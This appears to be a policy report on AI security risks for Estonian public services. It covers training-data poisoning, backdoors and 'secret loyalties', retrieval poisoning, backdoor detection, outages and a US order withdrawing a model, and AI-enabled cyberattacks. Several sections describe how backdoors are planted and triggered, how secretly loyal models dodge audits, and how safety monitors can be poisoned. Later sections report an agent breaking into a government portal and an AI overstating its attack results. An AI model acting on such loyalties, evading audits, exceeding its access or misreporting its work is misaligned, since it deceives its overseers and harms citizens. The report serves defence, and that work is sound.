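After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job. To poison these examples, an attacker usually needs access to the developer or to one of the contractors who write them. The state can inspect much more if it does the fine-tuning itself. For example, an agency that fine-tunes an open model on its old case files can read those files.

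A relatively small amount of poisoned data is enough at this stage too. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

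Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated that backdoor. But the same kind of training left the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents almost unchanged. The difference is likely due to the preference data, which dealt with harmful requests in both experiments. The first backdoor changed how the model handled those requests, while the second concerned computer commands, which the data didn't correct. An agency therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

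Adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass traits to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A copy trained on these 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

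Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combined the name Michael with a request for numbers, so the model had no way to tell which of the two went with German. The clean examples contained the same requests without the name, which left Michael as the only candidate. They express this in a simple model, in which the share of the planted behaviour that appears with the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)).

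Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 to illustrate the effect. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. Because the constants are illustrative, the match with the measured 72% is weak evidence for the explanation.

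Suppose the Unemployment Insurance Fund buys 5,000 sample letters from a contractor, trains a model on them and finds nothing wrong. It then adds 100,000 letters of its own. If the contractor's letters all share an unusual feature, such as a template, adding the Fund's own clean letters could activate the backdoor. The Fund should therefore test the model trained on the final mixture, though the test will reveal the backdoor only if it includes the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source before mixing data, but they haven't tested this. They also worked with small models and did not study pre-training. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared, so the effect depends on the clean data being similar to the poisoned data.

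### The finished model and its software

An attacker who can alter the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. Open models circulate through public sites such as Hugging Face, and the files can carry ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face in early 2024. The attackers exploited Pickle, a file format that can run code when a program opens the file, so the victim's computer can be compromised before the model answers any questions. Malicious models using the same weakness were still turning up a year later.

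Attackers can also compromise the software surrounding an AI system. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package to a public index under the name torchtriton, which belonged to a genuine component of the AI library PyTorch. The standard installer prioritized the public index, so it downloaded the attackers' version, which copied usernames and files from the victims' machines.

An agency's engineers can also activate a backdoor by accident. To run a large model on cheaper hardware, they often compress it by rounding its weights. Smith and Ingram cite research showing that an attacker can design a model so that the rounding triggers malicious behaviour. Tests on the original model would miss this, so the agency should test the compressed version it will actually use.

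An agency that downloads a model can scan the files, refuse formats that run code, and open each new model on an isolated machine first. If it uses a model over the internet, it can do none of this because the supplier holds the files.

### Documents that the service retrieves

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. Typically, software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the text of the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. An attacker only needs to get one false document into the collection and make it resemble the questions people ask.

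If an agency's chatbot retrieves answers from the agency's website, someone who can edit the site could add a page with a false deadline for appealing against a refused benefit. The chatbot would then give claimants the wrong date. The page contains no instruction to the model, so a filter for prompt injection would not catch it. If the chatbot searches the open web, the attacker doesn't need access to the agency's site. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay by Banerjee, warns that retrieval systems may get less oversight than the model.

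The document collection a chatbot draws on is probably the easiest part of the system to poison, but it is also the easiest to clean up. The agency can read every document in the collection and log which ones each answer used. Once it deletes a false page, the chatbot stops using that page and does not need retraining.

### What a poisoned model might do

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at its job. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and expect ordinary performance tests to catch it. They seem right about large drops in quality, but a model that misses slightly more VAT fraud than before might just seem to need updating.

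Political bias is harder to measure, but Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, because evaluators can ask political questions and read the answers. Such questioning works less well if the bias appears only in response to a trigger. Clarke and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment that planted such a bias in a model with 9 billion parameters. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%.

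Researchers have demonstrated triggered backdoors many times, and the DeepSeek case shows that planted text can reach a released model. Giving a model a "secret loyalty" is a more ambitious attack. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. A narrow loyalty appears only in certain situations, while a broad one would lead the model to look for opportunities to serve the actor in everything it does, and to choose its own methods.

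Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave open models with up to 32 billion parameters a narrow loyalty. They trained the models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations, and the models did so about 70% of the time. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician to ask about did not detect the loyalty. Training it took a set of about 60,000 examples, whereas a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, worked every time after about 900. This supports the suspicion that 250 documents would not be enough to produce complex behaviour.

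Nobody has demonstrated a broad loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce one, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the necessary awareness and independence. The closest public example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this, so the case shows what an undisclosed loyalty could look like but does not show that anyone planted one.

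The most serious scenarios, in which a loyal AI helps someone seize power, are forecasts. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note that Forethought published in January 2026, argues that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A benefits office has more reason to worry that a poisoned system will give claimants a false deadline.

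Too few real attacks have been recorded to show how common this kind of poisoning is. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 incident reports in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities. They point out that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after the system is in use. A lack of known cases in public services is therefore only weak evidence that their AI systems have not been poisoned.

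### Propaganda written for machines

In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many European languages. The Pravda network, as it is now called, published over 3.6 million articles that year. Its main purpose was apparently to flood the training data of language models, a tactic that researchers call "LLM grooming". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model from the Latvian company Tilde, summarises these findings and cites a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false stories that the network was spreading, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of those answers.

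Sceptics of the grooming theory reply that chatbots repeat claims from such sites mainly where good sources are missing. If the Pravda network invents an incident in a small town, the network may be the only publisher that has written about it. A chatbot that searches the web for the incident will then find little besides the network's articles, even if its training data was clean.

The two explanations predict different errors. If propaganda has changed the model, the chatbot should repeat the false stories even with web search switched off, and even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If missing sources are the cause, the errors should occur mainly on obscure subjects and mostly disappear when someone publishes a reliable account. NewsGuard's overall figure is compatible with both explanations.

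Missing sources are probably a better explanation than grooming for obscure stories. The 250-document result doesn't make grooming more plausible, because those documents taught a response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a huge number of accurate reports. But the sceptics' explanation isn't very reassuring for Estonia. Few news outlets publish in Estonian, and a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day can invent incidents faster than those outlets can investigate them.

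Tilde tried to keep the propaganda out of its model, which covers 34 European languages, including Estonian. Its developers removed websites on public and custom blacklists and sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language text on topics such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the official view. They concede that heavy filtering may lose some nuances of Russian-speaking society. That could matter to Estonia's Russian speakers if a public service used the model.

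It is unclear how well the filtering worked. The developers had not tested the finished model for political bias, and none of the established bias tests they reviewed covered Estonian. Banerjee and Aarne's view that evaluators can detect bias fairly easily may therefore hold for English but not for Estonian.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in models after training. This approach suits most governments, which receive a finished model and never see its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

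The programme produced two main detection methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, ideally by comparing them with those of a reference set of similar models. It is quick because it doesn't require running the model. It works best on small models, because in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. A tester might search for the shortest phrase that makes a model give the same wrong answer to many questions. If a very short phrase does this, the model probably has a backdoor. This method takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

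Either method can also raise an alarm when nobody has attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too. If a tax office finds that an odd phrase makes its model approve refunds, it may never learn whether someone planted the phrase. It has to deal with the weakness either way, but should be slow to accuse a foreign state.

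Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Their methods could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be sure the model was clean afterwards. An agency that confirms a backdoor should therefore replace the model if it can.

They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Research on the activity inside a model is somewhat more promising. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which simple tests of this activity detected one well-known family of planted backdoors. Whether such tests would work against an attacker who trains the model to evade them is still an open question.

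### Records, filters and signatures

Because inspecting a finished model is unreliable, it is important to control what goes into it. Provenance records list where each dataset and model came from and who changed it. They don't show that the data is clean, and are most useful after poisoning has been discovered. If a contractor turns out to have planted poisoned examples, an agency with good records can find every model trained on that contractor's examples. Agencies can fairly easily require such records for fine-tuning data, but for pre-training data they depend on what the developer is willing to disclose.

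Filters force an attacker to publish more documents. If 250 must get through and a filter removes 99%, the attacker has to publish 25,000. That would deter many individuals, but the Pravda network published that many articles in less than three days. Poisoned material may also look harmless. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, as though describing routine software, and Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists contained only numbers.

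Filtering works better on smaller sets of data with visibly suspicious content. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate samples of their training data, which exposed the loyalty that questioning had missed. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated samples were poisoned. When about 3% was, one of the three highest-rated samples was poisoned, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. These numbers are very small, but an agency could cheaply run such a check on any fine-tuning data it buys.

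A supplier's signature on the model file exposes tampering after the file was signed, but not poisoning before then. Compressing the model changes the file, so the supplier's signature no longer matches. The agency should therefore check the signature before compressing the model, then sign the compressed version itself.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from independent sources. Independent tools matter because the monitors that check AI systems are also models, so they can be poisoned too. The agenda cites a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier. Buying from several vendors helps against an insider at one company, but it helps less against poisoned text on the public web, since the vendors probably all collect much of the same material.

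Curated official sources are the most practical defence for a chatbot that answers questions about public services. If it retrieves only pages the agency has approved, outsiders can't get a false deadline into its answers just by publishing one. The agency still has to control who edits those pages, and the chatbot will have to decline questions they don't cover. Publishing clear official information in both Estonian and Russian would also help commercial chatbots by filling gaps that propaganda would otherwise occupy.

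None of this protects an agency from a backdoor already in its model. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, and ordinary software can block commands that are not on an approved list. The same safeguard limits prompt injection. It works even if no one knows who poisoned the model or how, but it does not stop the model from misleading citizens with false answers.

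## What happens when a public AI service is overloaded, broken or withdrawn?

An AI service has lost its availability when it gives no answers, or gives them too slowly or at a cost the agency can't afford. This differs from manipulation or poisoning, which makes a service give wrong answers. Attackers can make a service unavailable by flooding it with traffic or by sending requests that waste its computing time. A service can also become unavailable when infrastructure it shares with many others breaks down, or when the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws the model.

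When a public AI service fails or is withdrawn, the harm depends on what the AI was doing. If Bürokratt, the Estonian state's chatbot, stops responding, a woman who has lost her job has to search a website or phone someone instead. Her benefit claim can still go through, because the program that decides it follows written rules and doesn't use a language model. But if the login service fails, she can't file the claim, even if the AI is working.

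### Floods of traffic

A denial-of-service attack floods a server with junk traffic from many computers at once, often hijacked ones, so genuine visitors have to compete for the server's capacity. According to the Government Office of Estonia's *Risks*, a threat assessment, groups of politically motivated Russian hackers sent nearly three billion malicious requests to Estonian public-sector websites within four hours in 2024. The sites would normally take more than 25 years to receive that many.

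Most such attacks on Estonia now fail, as the 2025 figures showed, but the attackers have become more varied. RIA reports that pro-Palestinian groups joined the pro-Kremlin ones that year, and that the campaigns in April and May caused the most interruptions.

The Government Office also warns that attackers increasingly target name servers, which translate web addresses into the numbers computers use, and cloud and authentication services. An attacker who overloads one login service stops every service that relies on it, including those that are well protected themselves.

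Servers can also become overloaded without an attack. On 10 December 2025, an overload disrupted the system that Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board uses to identify people and issue identity documents. According to RIA's monthly bulletin, *Situation in cyberspace*, the disruption lasted 27 minutes around midday, when the Board's offices were open.

### Requests that waste computing time

An attacker can overload a language model with far fewer requests. A web server mostly sends out pages it has already stored, whereas a model has to run a new calculation for every token it produces. Long inputs are expensive too. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input of *n* tokens needs about

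*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

comparisons in each layer that makes them. A letter of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 and one of 100,000 tokens about five billion, or 10,000 times as many for 100 times the length. Developers have found shortcuts that reduce this, but long inputs still cost more.

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. These inputs raised the energy use of the tested models by a factor of 10 to 200. Newer models give attackers more opportunities because many work through a problem at length before answering, so a short puzzle can trigger a lot of computation. A document can also contain an injected instruction that keeps an agent repeating the same work, for example by telling it to recheck every attachment after each change.

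An agency may first notice the attack in its bill. Suppose it pays 10 euros per million tokens that its chatbot generates. An ordinary answer of 300 tokens costs 0.3 cents, and one that an attacker has stretched to 30,000 tokens costs 30 cents. If the attacker sends 100,000 such requests in a day, the agency pays 30,000 euros instead of 300. Yet this is little more than one request a second, so a filter designed to detect floods of requests would probably miss it.

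The agency can limit the length of each answer, the number of steps an agent may take and total spending. A single spending limit for the whole service is risky, because an attacker can shut the chatbot down for everyone by using up the budget. Limits per person are better, and Estonia's digital identity makes them easy to enforce for people who log in, but they are much harder to enforce on a chatbot open to anonymous visitors. Any limit will sometimes cut off a legitimate claimant with a long case file.

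### Failures of shared infrastructure

Two failures in December 2025 show how much Estonian services depend on the same systems. On 5 December, an outage at Cloudflare, a US company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites, made the websites of Estonia's government, parliament and police unreachable, along with the national authentication service, TARA. According to RIA, the disruption in Estonia lasted about 20 minutes. Cloudflare caused the fault when it changed its virtual firewall in response to a newly discovered vulnerability.

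On 17 December, RIA's own services failed from 5.35 p.m. to 5.52 p.m., including the state portal eesti.ee, TARA, and services of X-tee (the Estonian name for X-Road). A configuration error caused the failures, which began after a change at the data centre, and no attacker was involved in either case.

Both interruptions were short. A failure at a private contractor on 12 December stopped online sales of train tickets for almost four hours. South Korea had a much worse outage that autumn, after a battery fire broke out at a government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. The authorities shut down 647 government systems, including mobile identity and postal banking, and later revised the count of affected systems to 709. Some returned within days, but many took weeks. The fire also destroyed a storage system holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, which had no backup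 elsewhere.

The Korean state ran that data centre itself, so no foreign company or government could have switched it off. Controlling a system therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay available, especially when the state keeps many systems and their only copies in one building.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A service's availability is the share of time for which it works. Suppose a benefits assistant needs five things at once: the traffic filter in front of the website, the login service, the data exchange, the agency's own servers and the language model. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the assistant's availability is

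0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%.

Each of the assistant's five parts is down for about 9 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The assistant fails when any part does, so it would be down for about 44 hours a year if the failures never overlapped and about 9 if they always did. The real figure for such a chain lies in between, because some failures overlap. On 17 December, for example, a single error interrupted the portal, the login service and the data exchange together.

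With alternatives, overlapping failures do harm instead. Suppose the agency adds a second language model that can take over when the first one fails, and each is unavailable for a share *u* = 0.001 of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for *u*² of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that a share *b* of each model's downtime has a cause that hits both, such as a broken cloud region. The time with no working model is then roughly

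*bu* + ((1 − *b*)*u*)².

With *b* = 0.1, both models would be down together for 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long as before. One model alone would be down for almost nine hours, so the second still prevents about 90% of the downtime, but shared causes account for nearly all of what remains. It therefore makes sense to check what could stop both models before paying for the second.

Adding a second model also makes only one of the five parts more reliable. Even if the two models never failed together, failures in the other four parts would still take the assistant offline for 35 hours a year. An agency worried about outages might gain more from adding a second way to log in.

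Annual averages can also make a service look more reliable than its users find it. TARA was down for about 37 minutes in December, counting only the failures on the 5th and 17th, so it was available 99.92% of the time that month. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability over a year could meet that target even if the service were down for a whole working day, which could be the day benefits are due.

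### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the US company Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this.

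At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and said that all its other models would remain available.

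Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9.57 p.m. the model replied as usual. At 9.59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived, the script received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. It was almost 5 a.m. on Saturday in Tallinn, so an Estonian agency using Fable would probably have found out the model was unavailable when a program stopped working.

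The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It regularly uses such letters to restrict chip sales to China and doesn't publish them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Applying one to an AI model, and to foreigners everywhere, was new.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about the risk that goods will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud did not count as an export. An Anthropic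 customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

The technical grounds were also disputed. Anthropic says every older and weaker model it tested, including some from competitors, could reproduce the demonstration in the Amazon report. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter against the restrictions. Whoever was right, a foreign agency could have lost the model because of a finding that experts disputed, under an order it couldn't read. A court would probably have taken longer to decide than the ban lasted.

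On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. If an agency had no replacement and no other failure that year, the outage would reduce its service's availability to about 95%, a loss ten times that from the chain of five.

Fable also behaved differently after it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Those requests then went to Opus 4.8. An agency that had tested Fable in June would have needed to retest it in July.

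### What foreign and public users lost

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled without warning. It names none of them. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few public bodies could have come to depend on it, and those that had could fall back on Anthropic's older models. The order therefore probably interrupted little public business. It would have done much more damage if agencies had been using the model for a year.

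The best-documented public body affected is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which lost an offer of access rather than a running service. Anthropic had proposed giving it access to Mythos in late May. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes how ENISA was shut out while some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version.

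After the controls ended, Mythos 5 initially remained limited to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA began testing it only in September and did not get the newer version, 5.1. Three months is a long delay for an agency whose job is to find weaknesses before attackers do. The US order explains only part of the delay, since the two sides had also spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have.

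Britain's status as a US ally did not help it get an exemption from the order. The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for one, and a source close to President Trump reportedly said there was "zero chance" of it. Britain's AI Security Institute had even tested both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

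The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). In Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, the French deputy Paul Midy asked what people would say if France's nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump. The comparison is a stretch, because the model had been available only since Tuesday, but it reflects what worried European politicians. They had planned for suppliers failing or raising prices, but much less for an allied government ordering a supplier to stop.

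### Whether the market takes care of availability

For short technical failures, the evidence supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that the market already protects availability. Cloudflare's breakdown affected Estonia for only about 20 minutes, and a company that left its customers offline for days would soon lose them.

However, incentives only affect decisions the company is free to make. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its newest models running and publicly disagreed with the order, but it still switched them off within hours. A higher price or a stricter contract would not have kept them running.

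The market also gives no one a reason to prevent shared failures. No company earns money by making sure that Estonia's parliament, police and national login service don't all depend on Cloudflare to filter their traffic. Each public body may have chosen Cloudflare sensibly, because it offers good protection against floods of traffic. A supplier that charges by the token also earns money from wasteful requests, at least until it runs short of capacity.

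Banerjee and Aarne's claim is therefore roughly right for brief faults at a single company, but wrong for political withdrawal and for failures that hit many services at once. The state has to plan for those two cases itself, in large part through its choice of suppliers.

### Options for a small state

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and control the digital systems it depends on without needing permission from another state or a company. Governments use the term differently. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, argues that the US government's version now closely resembles China's, in which the state asserts control. For a country the size of Estonia, the practical question is how much independence it has the resources to maintain, and for which services.

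| Option | Cost | Capability | Risk of tampering | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign provider | Low to start with | Highest, while access lasts | The agency can't inspect the model | The provider or its government can end access |
| Several foreign providers | Higher, since each model needs testing | High | More companies to trust, but the agency can compare answers | No single company can end the service, but one government might |
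| Open-weight model run at home | Computers and specialist staff | About six months behind | The agency can scan the files, but a backdoor may remain | Nobody can recall the copy |
| Domestic model | Highest | Probably well behind | The state can inspect the training data | Greatest, apart from the chips |
| Capacity shared with allies | Divided among members | Depends on joint spending | Depends on the partners' checks | Needs the partners' agreement |

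A single foreign provider is the easiest choice and often the most capable, but the provider sets the terms. Anthropic, for example, required customers who used Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A tax office or hospital might be unable to accept this condition.

An agency with several providers can switch if one has an outage or a dispute with its government. An analyst quoted in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* recommends "model-agnostic" software designs, which don't depend on one particular model. ENISA benefited from having a second supplier. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI when it finally received Mythos 5.

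But two American companies can fail for the same reason. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This was a milder measure, because it held back a new release rather than interrupting a service in use. Still, it shows that *b*, the share of failures in common, is well above zero for suppliers under the same government. Another analyst in the Computer Weekly article therefore suggests closer ties with countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

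Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and once an agency has a copy on its own computers, no supplier can switch it off. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, puts such models about six months behind the leading proprietary ones. This gap matters a great deal to an agency searching for unknown software flaws, but very little to a chatbot that explains when to apply for parental benefit.

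Tampering is the harder problem, because testing can't rule out a backdoor. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce the Amazon demonstration, is free to download, but it is Chinese, and Estonia may not want a Chinese model near its registers. The agency would also take over the supplier's other duties, including protection against floods and a second site in case of fire.

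A domestic model would give the state more say over the training data and the language. In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), the engineering professor Tauno Otto argues that a small state can gain some independence in software by using EU money to build tailored language models. His colleague Maksim Jenihhin points out that Estonia would still need foreign chips. A ban on chip sales would take effect more slowly than the loss of a hosted model, because the country could keep running the computers it already has, though it couldn't expand or replace them.

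Money is the main obstacle. The United Kingdom is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, or about £23 per person. At the same rate, Estonia would spend around £30 million, far less than it costs to train a leading model. In Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a minister told the Lords that even Britain's fund is not meant to replace foreign cloud providers or make the country self-sufficient. Another minister said the aim is to develop technologies that no one else can do without. This might give Britain some bargaining power, but few countries of 1.3 million people could do the same across a whole industry.

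Copying a foreign model's abilities is also difficult. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The French council notes that Fable 5 automatically slowed down when it detected repeated distillation attempts.

Sharing capacity with allies spreads the cost. The European Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for access to advanced models, and expect a secure testing platform to be ready by the end of 2026. That platform is for testing models, so it would not keep a benefits chatbot running. Members of a larger scheme to share capacity would need to agree beforehand who gets priority when everyone needs it at once. Some allies might also get better access than others. New Statesman (2026) describes a scenario called Europe 2031, in which the United States gives Britain first-class access to AI because of their intelligence ties,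 while most European countries are in the second tier.

For routine public services, the most sensible arrangement is probably to use a commercial model every day and keep a smaller open-weight model in reserve on Estonian computers. A foreign government's order could stop the commercial model but not the reserve, while a fire in a Tallinn data centre would probably leave the commercial model running. The reserve model would give somewhat worse answers, but it would not need to match Fable 5, because a service relying on Fable 5 alone would have shown only an error message on the morning of 13 June. The agency would have to keep testing the reserve model and rehearse the switch to it.

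## How is AI turned against digital states?

Prompt injection and poisoning target a state's own AI. But attackers can also use AI as a tool, and an AI agent can break into systems on its own. Governments reported both in 2026. Britain and Canada said that attackers had used AI tools against them, and Australia learned that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health portal while doing research.

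### What AI changes for an attacker

AI makes attempts cheaper, so more targets become worth attacking. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, success is worth *V* to the attacker, and the attempt costs *c*. It pays to try when

*pV* > *c*.

If a small agency's portal has *p* = 0.01 and *V* = 20,000 euros, an attempt is worth 200 euros on average. A criminal won't use two days of a skilled person's time on that, but might well spend 20 euros on running an AI agent. Spies don't value targets in euros, but they too have a limited number of skilled people. Cheap attempts therefore matter most for the minor parts of a state, such as statistics portals and municipal websites, whose best protection was that they weren't worth the effort of attacking. In Estonia, an intruder who took over a small agency's systems could also misuse whatever access other agencies had granted that agency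 on X-Road.

AI also lets one group attack many targets at once. According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in October 2026 that attackers use AI to link the stages of an attack and repeat them across many targets, while people still choose the targets. The clearest public example came in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a handful of decision points. Few of the attempts succeeded, and the model's reports exaggerated its results, for instance by listing logins that didn't work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't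 easily check its percentages.

Attackers also need less and less time to exploit a newly published flaw. When a supplier releases a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists and can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), the Google-owned security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. An agency that installed fixes once a month would usually have been in time in 2018, but by 2023 it would have been exposed for about 25 days if a fix came out just after its monthly update.

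These averages cover only flaws that Mandiant knew attackers had used, and attackers ignore most flaws. Mandiant also left out 15 extreme cases, which would have raised the 2023 average from five days to 47. Most importantly, the fall came before language models could do much of this work, so AI can hardly have caused it. AI may now be shortening the time further. The Canadian centre says that AI helps attackers find and use well-known weaknesses more quickly, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026).

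### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pension and most benefits for people of working age, and it spends more than any other British department. In late November 2026 it discovered an intruder and shut down its online services.

Accounts differ on when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) noticed the attack. Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, puts the first suspicious activity on the evening of Wednesday 25 November, while Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) puts detection on Thursday night. The shutdown began on Thursday. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), published at 8.11 on Friday morning, described it as a precaution. On Saturday the department confirmed a deliberate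 attack.

People could no longer go online to claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, or Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the costs of a disability. They also couldn't report changes to an existing claim online or use Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death to several public bodies at once. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit lost access to the online journals they use to deal with the department. If the woman who had lost her job lived in Britain, she could not have applied online that week, though the department said it could backdate new claims where appropriate.

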